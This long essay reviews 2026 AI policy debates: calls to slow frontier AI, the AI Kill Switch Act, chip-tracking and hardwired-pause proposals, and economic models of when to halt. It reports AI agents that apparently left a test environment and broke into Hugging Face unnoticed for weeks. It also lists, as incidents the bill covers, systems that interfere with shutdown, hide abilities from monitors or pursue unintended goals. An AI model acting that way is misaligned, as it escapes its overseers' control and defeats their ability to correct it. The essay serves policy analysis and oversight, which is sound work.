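In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on alignment. He proposed giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to AI companies, and coordinating the pace of development first within the United States and then worldwide.

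Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step would give outsiders better information but would not slow development. The steps that would slow it depended on competitors and governments.

Amodei's competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 23 September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down. This was a large change for people who had been told for years that no company would ever say such a thing.

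President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them. The question is fair, but such a request can also be a reason to believe the leaders' warnings, because people are usually more credible when they ask for something that would hurt them. This would not apply if, as Ng suspects, the rules would mostly hurt smaller competitors.

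Trump also argued that slowing down would let China catch up. TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier* reports that China's government was dismissive too. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger, and Beijing called this fearmongering from a Cold War playbook. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that calls for a slowdown "don't have much bite" while both governments want to keep going.

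### What Washington and Beijing did

Two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, two members of the US Congress, one from each party, introduced a bill requiring shutdown methods. In the same month, a bipartisan group of legislators proposed audits of AI companies and a power to restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Passing a law was harder. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in mid-September that AI legislation could not be rushed. The House had one week left before a break that would last until after the November elections. Some Democrats asked him to delay the break until the House passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Sanders and Casar presented their bill to ban superintelligence the following week. It had little chance of passing in a Republican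 Congress that could not agree on much weaker measures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Late in September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Three days later he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord on AI safety. The accord was largely consistent with his statement, because it was voluntary and did not oblige anyone to slow down. It provided for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026). Trump's administration has also ruled out requiring developers to get a licence before they release a new model, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence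 ban* reports.

Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Eleven days earlier, China had accused Amodei of fearmongering.

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, so that neither would misread the other in an emergency, and that August they agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests. The hotline did not remove any missiles, but it was part of a period in which the two sides learned to make agreements, and the AI dialogue could help in the same way. The dialogue has not yet produced any limit on AI development, and Nautilus wrote late in 2026 that both governments taking part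 had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

### What voters wanted

Two thirds of Americans, including supporters of both parties, think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours. Some may think so because they fear for their jobs or dislike chatbots in schools, so we can't tell from this figure how many would support a halt.

In November 2026, local ballots across the United States included about 45 measures on data centres, and voters passed about 33 restrictive ones, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Most of the concern was about electricity bills, noise and the strain on local services. These votes may slow AI a little by making data centres harder to build, but a company that can't build in one county can look for another. The results show that voters will restrict the AI industry when the harms are local and easy to see, but the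 risk of losing control of AI is neither local nor easy to see.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the same elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, wants her party to begin with a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Both versions of the ban bill were still in committee after the elections. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack in August, and other state officials asked the company to preserve its documents.

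### Wang's warning

On 21 November a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with help from Claude. Raj notes in *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026) that other mathematicians had not yet confirmed the proof. But the next day Alexandr Wang, who runs AI development at Meta, took the claim as the starting point for a long public warning.

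Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will greatly affect the future. He thinks models no longer lack intelligence but still need specialised knowledge, practical connections to other systems, and experiments. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits, and he called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable "lazy" thinking.

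William Fithian, the Berkeley statistician who criticised METR's chart, agreed with most of this. But Common Dreams reports that he told his followers Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian wants companies to stop training frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates with China. Wang replied to doubts about Meta in a separate post, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and had been a leader on the White House accord. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had urged all laboratories to devote most of their computing power to customers rather than to AI that improves itself.

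Wang's warning is worth taking seriously because he can see unreleased models and has a financial reason to keep building. It is still one executive's judgement, prompted by a proof that might be wrong. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied that there was no risk of superintelligence and that the real danger was the people who control the technology. Eight days after Wang's post, Amodei published his outline for a law.

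### What to expect from the next incident

Someone who favours waiting can be fairly satisfied with 2026. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the incident showed what was wrong while the damage could still be repaired. OpenAI, the company responsible, published an embarrassing account of it, let independent researchers investigate, paused some training and improved its monitoring. OpenAI says its new system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody could have written the monitoring rules so well in 2023, because nobody knew that agents would behave like this.

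If this reading is right, developers will catch the next incident earlier, and it will do less damage. They will also pause for longer if the danger is greater, and the new Congress will turn the best of the voluntary measures into law. The September incident gives this some support, because the model gained only limited internet access and OpenAI contained it.

The other reading is that experts argued over what the attack meant, companies paused for a few weeks on terms they set themselves, and development then went on much as before. If so, the next serious incident will bring another round of statements, bills and short pauses, and training will resume when the company is satisfied, whether or not outsiders have checked the repairs. This reading also fits the events of September, when OpenAI decided on its own to restart training and did so within 11 days.

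Companies stopped valuable work, and their leaders asked for rules that would have been embarrassing to request a few years earlier, so the strong claim that no sign will bring action is false. This looks more like the gradual spread of concern that Grace describes than like everyone doing nothing. But the binding measures proposed in response had not become law, and so far action has depended on the goodwill of companies that have strong reasons to continue.

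The response also depended on luck. The July agents left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read, and their victim was a technology company that noticed the intrusion. A less obvious incident might bring no response. Late in 2026, air traffic control, banking and communication networks failed in several countries within a few days, and Nautilus reports that people feared AI-powered attacks. Failures like these can't trigger a safeguard until someone has established the cause.

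A much worse incident might have the opposite effect. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus that politicians could quickly change their minds about what response is reasonable if attacks crippled essential services. In *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026), John Thornhill fears that a disaster would bring public fury and excessive regulation. Governments would then be acting on a clear sign, but with the haste that supporters of waiting and supporters of early preparation both want to avoid.

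The new Congress is the next test of the two readings. A Democratic majority could pass a law on frontier AI in 2027, but Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

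## How a stop mechanism would work and how long it would take to build

OpenAI could have ended the July attack on Hugging Face with an emergency shutdown, because the agents ran on computers it controlled. To halt the development of new systems, governments would have to find most of the world's advanced AI chips, control what their owners do with them, and keep this up for years.

### Turning off a running system

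Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House on 23 July 2026. A draft of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so Lieu and Moran had started work before they could have known about it.

The bill would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. A company that offers such a system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, would have to be able to stop it from answering, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down completely. The company would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the detailed rules.

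The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Examples include a system interfering with an instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities from a monitor, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or unexpectedly causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. Disobedience could cost it $20 million a day.

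The bill does not count events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" as covered incidents, so OpenAI could argue that the July attack was exempt because it began in a test. The secretary could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill also seems to be written for commercial products, so it might not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. It does not require companies to be able to stop training, so a company could obey a shutdown order and keep building its next model.

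Shutting down a system is difficult in practice because other services may depend on it. If a hospital or an electricity company runs its software on a model, turning off the model could cause some of the harm that the shutdown was meant to prevent. The bill directs the secretary to consider this risk, and to consider making companies able to move such services to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version costs little to keep but may share the flaw that led to the shutdown. A backup from a different company avoids this, but someone has to pay for it and test it. An official who knows that hospitals have no backup will hesitate to order a shutdown.

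The bill, H.R. 9917 in the US Congress, has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027. On 6 August Lieu told CNBC that it needed to pass this year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

### Why a halt would start with chips

Frontier AI depends on ideas, data, researchers and computing power. Ideas are easy to copy and hard to see, but computing power comes from chips that people have to manufacture, ship, house and supply with electricity. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months.

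Very few companies can supply what AI chips require. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the chips on ASML's machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for mirrors. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, so smuggling is unlikely. PauseAI names three suppliers of silicon wafers, Shin-Etsu, Sumco and Siltronic. Three more companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips need.

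Some of these bottlenecks affect AI much more than other industries. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video, cites an estimate that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's fast memory and of its capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. A limit on packaging or memory would therefore mainly affect AI, while closing the factories that print advanced processors would also stop production of many phones and laptops.

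China has tried hardest to build the whole supply chain at home. Fithian says it can make the second-best kind of chip-printing machine but still needs foreign components. China competes despite this dependence. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* reports that the Chinese company Zhipu built a recent model with Huawei's chips and sells it far more cheaply than comparable American models. The supplier countries could slow China, but a lasting halt would need China's agreement.

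### From counting chips to enforcing a limit

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list 35 measures that a halt might use and rate how ready the technology for each is. They rate 15 as high, meaning there is no technological obstacle, 12 as medium, meaning a lot of work remains, and 8 as low, meaning nobody has a working prototype. They call these ratings preliminary. All three researchers work for MIRI, which wants a halt.

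Governments would begin by finding the chips. Manufacturers and distributors have records of who bought them, and Fithian points out that American companies have a tax reason to declare expensive equipment. Inspectors could compare these records with the chips they count in data centres. Their work would be easier if owners had to move their chips to a few declared sites.

The next step is to control production. Governments could limit how many chips a factory makes, decide which designs it may produce, or close it. Other countries could confirm a closure from satellite images and electricity use. Barnett and colleagues describe a halt that relies mainly on this step, a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips. Rivals could check it without entering each other's data centres. But the moratorium would leave existing chips running. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues expected the world's AI computing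 power to grow tenfold within two years, so each year of delay would make such a moratorium less useful.

Inspectors would also have to see what existing chips are doing, mainly to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Training usually involves much heavier traffic between chips, so network measurements can help. According to If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, inspectors have to take these measurements inside the data centre with today's chips. Future chips could securely report their own activity, allowing remote checks.

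Governments also need a rule for the inspectors to apply. MIRI has drafted a treaty in which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The ban's limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 1047, which did not ban training, and about a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4. People could keep using existing models that governments considered safe.

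The draft treaty also restricts research that would let people build dangerous models with less computing power. This is the hardest part to check, because an experiment needs far fewer chips than a frontier training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests allowing chips to run only approved models that cannot help with such research. But developers cannot yet reliably remove that ability from a model. The scheme would also need proof of which model each chip was running, which is difficult to get when companies keep their hardware and software secret. Barnett and colleagues also suggest tracking where leading researchers work, which many people would object to even if they accepted inspections of data centres.

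Finally, someone has to enforce the limit. The supplier countries could refuse to supply a violator with chips and machines, which would hurt a small country more than China. Chips could also be designed to enforce the limit. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which each section of a chip generates a random number, and an authority sends back a digitally signed licence for that number. The chip checks the signature with a key built into its circuits and does not work unless the signature is valid. The owner cannot reuse an old licence because the next random number will be different.

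The authority could stop the chips in this design by not issuing new licences. An owner could block a remote shutdown command by disconnecting the chips, but here disconnected chips would run out of licences. The paper's example assumes two licences a day for each section, so a halt would take effect quickly. However, the design needs new chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reports that enforcement features are still mostly policy proposals rather than something engineers could build. It looks for ways to slow AI on a chip, because turning off the whole chip would also interrupt any other work on the same system.

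### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere, including Fithian and Holliday, proposed a halt that would need less monitoring over time. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. Three authors from Berkeley summarised the plan in Mint.

To train a model, chips run it, calculate how each of its weights should change, update the weights, and repeat this many times. To use a finished model, they only need to run it. A chip made only for running models can therefore leave out operations that training requires. A manufacturer can go further and build the weights of one approved model into the circuits. Such chips exist, but they are a poor investment while new models keep replacing old ones. A pause on new models would remove that disadvantage.

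The three authors think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Their plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can check that the other has. Scientists could still use training chips for declared projects in internationally governed "preserves".

Hardware would not enforce the pause at first, because factories would need time to switch to the new designs and the chips that trained Astra would still exist. Until inference-only chips replaced the old ones, governments would have to register nearly all the old chips and monitor their use. The plan would therefore begin with the same counting and inspection as MIRI's treaty, and its advantage would come later, when few training chips were left to inspect.

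It may also be hard to design a chip that cannot train. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that owners could probably convert some current inference chips to training without much effort, so future inference chips would have to be unusually bad at training. Companies can also improve a finished model through further training, which needs less computing power than training one from scratch, or by giving it better tools, which needs no training. AI would probably keep improving during a hardwired pause, though more slowly.

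The paper acknowledges that the companies whose models governments approved could become privileged monopolists. Ng's complaint that big firms shut out competitors would then be justified, unless governments also regulated the approved companies' prices.

### How long each part would take

Barnett and colleagues rate readiness but don't convert their ratings into years, and a high rating means only that nobody has to invent anything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates one to four years for inference-only chips.

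| Part of a halt | Readiness in 2025 | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing chip sales and inspecting data centres | High | Legal powers and trained staff at home, an agreement abroad |
| Closing chip factories and confirming the closure | High | A decision by the countries that have them |
| Moving chips into declared data centres | Medium | Orders that owners obey, and enough suitable sites |
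| Inference-only chips | Medium | Designs that prevent training (1–4 years), then mass production |
| Monitoring AI research | Medium | An agreed definition of dangerous research, and access to researchers' work |
| Location tracking and use limits inside chips | Low | Working prototypes, then replacement of the chips now in use |

A government in a hurry could use cruder methods. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the United States could order companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. This would mainly require good records and people to check them. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how rival states that do not trust each other's monitoring could, as a last resort, power off their AI chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. The technology for this already exists, but a shutdown would also end the services people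 use AI for.

The lead time therefore depends on how much of AI's benefit a government wants to keep. A government could impose a crude halt at home within months if it had the legal authority. Building a halt that leaves existing AI running and that rivals can trust would take years.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a slowdown would not have to wait for new chips. It proposes sending American and Chinese inspectors into the AI companies, with physical access and permission to read messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. The inspectors would rely on monitoring systems that the companies already operate. This is the strongest argument that a stop mechanism could be built quickly, but it replaces the technical problem with a political one, because each country would be opening its most valuable companies to its main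 rival. The proposal also depends on the quality of the companies' monitoring, and OpenAI's own staff, with full access, failed for weeks to notice what their agents were doing.

Better equipment could let inspectors confirm what chips are doing without reading a company's secrets. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME in August, describes a small group of engineers developing this technology. Fithian says such tools are unfinished and will probably take some time to become reliable.

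In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to speed up this work, although they are not sure that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the drawbacks. If slowing becomes necessary, they want companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or spreading existing AI. They say this selective approach will be impossible without preparation now.

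Past arms control agreements give a rough idea of how long the diplomacy might take. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1981, signed a treaty in December 1987 and started inspecting each other's sites the following July. The Chemical Weapons Convention took about twelve years to negotiate and more than four more to come into force. Inspections can start within months once both sides want them, but reaching that point may take years.

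A halt with American and Chinese inspectors would probably take a year or two to set up after both governments had decided on it. A halt enforced by the chips themselves would probably take at least five years, because engineers would have to finish the designs, factories produce the chips, and owners replace their old ones. These are guesses that could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and a crisis could shorten the time needed.

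Waiting also makes the job larger. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* supports strict controls but concedes that they become less effective each year as more chips enter circulation and more countries learn to make them. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking of chips to begin soon for the same reason. Governments that start a register now would have to find the chips already sold, and by 2030 there might be many times as many.

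### Fewer chips for the same result

The most serious technical objection is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that rate continued through a ten-year halt, the amount would halve fifteen times. Someone could then do with three chips what once took 100,000, and no inspector could find so few.

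Progress would probably be slower during a halt, because researchers learn much of this by training models. The outcome depends heavily on how much slower:

| Time for the computing power needed to halve | Chips needed after ten years for a job that now takes 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 8 months (the past rate) | 3 |
| 16 months | About 550 |
| 32 months | About 7,400 |

An installation of 7,400 chips is still a sizeable data centre that uses a lot of electricity, but one with 550 would be much easier to miss. Existing AI systems might also help researchers find better methods, which would push the result back toward the first row. *Is a pause enforceable?* introduces a paper on whether every policy has such a breakdown point, a size below which training runs become too small to police.

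The case for a ten-year halt thus depends on research slowing greatly. MIRI would restrict the research itself. Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades. The Berkeley paper is closer to that view than its headline figure suggests, since it says the duration depends on gains in efficiency.

### Hidden chips and exported chips

A country might build a secret data centre or leave some chips out of the count. The Berkeley authors reply that an evader who wanted to go well beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to persuade everyone else that those chips were doing ordinary work. Fithian says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. If he is right, a secret Chinese project on that scale would use a large part of the country's chips, and it would be hard to explain why those chips weren't in normal use.

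Chips that companies have already exported are a bigger problem. American licences for sales to China require exporters to identify the final users and prevent resale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that this is hard to verify because buyers can redirect chips after import, shell companies can hide who owns them, and China deliberately mixes civilian and military work. Beijing also has little reason today to help Washington trace the chips. A treaty could improve matters, because Beijing would need to provide a count that Washington believed to keep the agreement alive.

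The first count of chips would not have to be perfect. Suppose inspectors missed 20,000 chips, a fifth of what OpenAI used for Astra. Their owner could not train a comparable model in the same time with today's methods. But if training methods kept getting more efficient at the past rate, 20,000 chips would be enough after about 19 months. Missed chips would become more dangerous the longer the halt lasted, so inspectors would have to keep searching.

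### If the other side continues

The United States could stop alone for a while, and how long depends on how far ahead it is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would therefore slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less to copy. The article uses this to defend limiting American companies' resources and delaying their model releases. The argument supports a complete stop less well, because Chinese companies could copy the last American models and then continue on their own.

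*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this competition mathematically. When the country that is behind keeps racing, domestic rules that make the leader's own AI safer can make the world less safe. If the two countries instead agree to pause, their computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats in the fifth year can move past the agreed limit on AI much faster than one that cheats in the first, even though both start from the same level of AI. The other country then has less time to notice and respond.

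Inspectors would have to detect violations faster each year unless the countries stopped adding training chips. The hardwired pause stops them from adding more, which is a good reason to prefer it to a pause on training alone. Under any agreement, though, the less a country trusted the other's monitoring, the closer both would have to come to the last resort of powering off their chips.

### When the halt ends

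A halt could make AI more dangerous later if companies restarted with far more computing power than they had when they stopped. Researchers call this stored potential for rapid progress an overhang. *Agreements Have a Clock* summarises Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. If production of training chips continued during the pause, companies could make several years of progress very quickly after the restart, when the next steps would take AI beyond human experts.

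*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares this danger with the benefit of extra time for safety research. In its main scenario, a 12-month pause at the beginning adds 0.028 to the running total of risk, because even an AI model that nobody is improving carries some risk. The safety research done during the pause then reduces the total by 0.201. The advantage shrinks as AI becomes more capable, because the company spends the pause with a more dangerous model. A pause that starts about 13 months into the scenario does as much harm as good, and a later one does more harm than good.

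The dates and sizes come from assumptions, so they should not guide policy directly. One assumption is that doubling the speed of progress doubles the risk at each step. If danger rises faster than speed, a rapid catch-up after the halt would do more damage than the model shows. The general result, which favours having a stop mechanism ready early, is more believable than the numbers.

The hardwired pause would leave a smaller overhang than Plan A would, because the stock of training chips would shrink while the pause lasted. Researchers might still have collected years of untested ideas, and factories could eventually switch back to training chips. Governments could let production resume slowly and approve larger training runs one step at a time, but they would have to keep the inspectors and the controls on chip factories after the halt officially ended.

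## What each mistake costs: a worked comparison

A stop mechanism requires money and political effort even if nobody ever uses it, and restricting AI that turns out to be safe needlessly delays its benefits. But if AI is dangerous and nobody stops it in time, the loss could be far larger. Economists compare mistakes like these by multiplying each loss by its probability and adding up the results. They also include the value of what people may learn by deciding later.

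### The value of deciding later

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed why it can be better to delay a step that nobody can undo. Suppose a government can flood a valley to build a dam worth 100. The wild valley is equally likely to be worth 0 or 160, and a survey will show which by next year. On average the valley is worth 80, so a government that had to choose today would build. If it waits, half the time it builds the dam a year late, for a benefit of, say, 90, and half the time it keeps a valley worth 160. That averages 125, which is 25 more than building today, and this difference is the option value of waiting.

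The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than most economists recognise, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, a step that is hard to reverse, and a chance to learn more. The OECD also points out that a policy's costs can be as irreversible as the benefits lost without it. For example, money spent on a fishing fleet is lost if the fish run out, because the boats have no other use.

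Both sides of the AI debate can therefore claim option value. People who fear loss of control would delay training a more powerful system because they see it as the step that is hard to reverse, like building the dam. People who fear restrictions see legislation that way and would delay it instead, since patients whom AI might have saved will die in the meantime and a country that gives up its lead may never get it back. Anyone using the theory to choose between them must first judge which loss is larger and harder to reverse.

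The speed of learning matters too. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through a simple climate model in which waiting can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and the climate could tip suddenly. AI resembles the second case if its abilities grow faster than researchers' understanding of them.

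An option is also worth less if a rival can take it away. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that the standard theory predicts delay when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are speeding up. Tan explains this as a race in which each side moves early to stop the other from getting there first.

### Models of when to slow down

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built one of the first economic models of how fast society should adopt a technology like AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case it does more damage the more powerful it is, and some sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back.

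Each year without a disaster makes it slightly less likely that one is coming. In the numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if so, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. A sector should switch when its yearly gain from switching exceeds the long-run loss from getting stuck, multiplied by the chance of a disaster that year and the chance of getting stuck. Sectors where the damage would be smallest switch first.

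The example assumes that the old technology grows by 2% a year, that half the sectors would get stuck, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, it should ideally take about 40 years to spread through the whole economy. If it grows by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because it would do more damage, and because most of its benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay loses little.

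In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses and faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution. They chose the 20% by doubling a survey figure for existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters. Their model is about adoption, so it doesn't cover a danger that starts inside a laboratory.

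Two of its assumptions matter a great deal. One is that society learns about the danger at the same rate however little it uses the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that regulators learn by watching people use AI. Faster adoption is then generally better because it reveals harms sooner, and the case for it is stronger if people can reverse the adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* describes this as turning the precautionary argument "on its head". Gans's argument is a formal version of Narayanan and Kapoor's case for learning from use, and it has the same weakness, which is that people must be able to survive the harm they learn from.

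Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a compromise in which the regulator decides whether a system can go straight to the public or must first go through a trial in a "sandbox". After the trial, the regulator approves or withdraws the system. This works only if the sandbox contains the system, but the attack on Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI believed was isolated.

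Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They recommend a cap on how fast a company may scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The company in their model gains more than society does if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad, so if the company chooses to go slower than the cap, society is better off too. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, and that it is the only such policy a regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. Going slowly keeps open the option of halting later, but that option is worth little if nobody can carry out a halt.

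Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 pause letter looks premature in hindsight, but the current version of their paper is dated June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

The other important assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that its typical household never dies. Real people die, so a 40-year delay is not a small loss for them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) counts only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises average life expectancy unless the risk exceeds about 97%, because survivors would live for so long.

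That model leaves out how unequally the gains would be distributed, and Bostrom's later models give less extreme results. Under many assumptions, he finds it best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Even that plan needs a working stop mechanism. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says it omits other important considerations.

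A delay also needs to reduce the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a scenario in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Doing safety research first reduces this to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. But the paper points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If it provides less than about half of what the scenario assumes, no policy can keep the risk under the chosen limit without delaying AI by more than a year.

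### An example with invented numbers

A much simpler calculation shows how the main arguments in this debate relate to each other. All its numbers are invented, and the losses could be measured in any unit.

- There is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If nobody stops it, the loss is 1,000.
- Restricting AI costs 60, whenever the government does it.
- If the danger is real, a clear sign appears in time with probability 50%. If AI is safe, there is a 10% chance of a false alarm. The government restricts AI in both cases.
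- A restriction that follows a clear sign prevents the loss 20% of the time if nobody has prepared, and 70% of the time if somebody has. Preparation costs 5.
- A restriction imposed now prevents the loss 70% of the time.

Start with a government that waits without preparing. If the danger is real and a clear sign appears, it pays 60 for a restriction that fails 80% of the time, so the expected cost is 60 + 800 = 860. If no sign appears, it loses 1,000. These are equally likely, so a real danger costs 930 on average. If AI is safe, a false alarm costs 60 one time in ten, or 6 on average. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives:

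- Wait: (0.1 × 930) + (0.9 × 6) = 98.4

A government that restricts AI now pays 60 for certain and still loses 1,000 if the danger is real and the restriction fails:

- Restrict now: 60 + (0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000) = 90

If the government prepares and then waits, a late restriction fails only 30% of the time. A real danger that gives a clear sign then costs 60 + 300 = 360, and the average cost of a real danger falls to 680:

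- Prepare, then wait: 5 + (0.1 × 680) + (0.9 × 6) = 78.4

Preparing is cheapest here, but other assumptions give other answers:

| What changes | Wait | Restrict now | Prepare, then wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.4 | 90 | 78.4 |
| The danger has a 1% chance of being real | 15.2 | 63 | 17.7 |
| The danger has a 20% chance of being real | 190.8 | 120 | 145.8 |
| A real danger gives a clear sign only 10% of the time | 104 | 90 | 104 |
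| A restriction imposed now works only 20% of the time | 98.4 | 140 | 78.4 |

If the danger is very unlikely, waiting has the lowest cost. If its probability is above about 13%, restricting AI now has the lowest cost, provided the restriction works. In the last row, where it doesn't work, restricting now has the highest cost, because a government that restricts AI before anyone has built a stop mechanism may bear the full cost of the restriction and get little protection. Since working stop mechanisms would take months or years to build, 20% may be closer to the truth today than 70%.

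Preparation helps a waiting government only if the danger is real and gives a clear sign in time. In those cases, it raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, which is worth 500. Preparation costs 5, so it is worth doing if the chance of such a case is above 1%. With the original numbers, that chance is 10% × 50% = 5%. If clear signs come only 10% of the time, it is exactly 1%, and preparing is no better than waiting unprepared.

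The fire-alarm argument and the stop-button argument are therefore in tension. Yudkowsky says no clear sign will come, while many supporters of a stop mechanism say people should build it now and keep it until they need it. If Yudkowsky is right, a government that waits for a clear sign before using the mechanism will probably never use it in time, and building it will have achieved almost nothing. Events after the warnings of 2026 don't support putting the chance of timely use near zero or near one.

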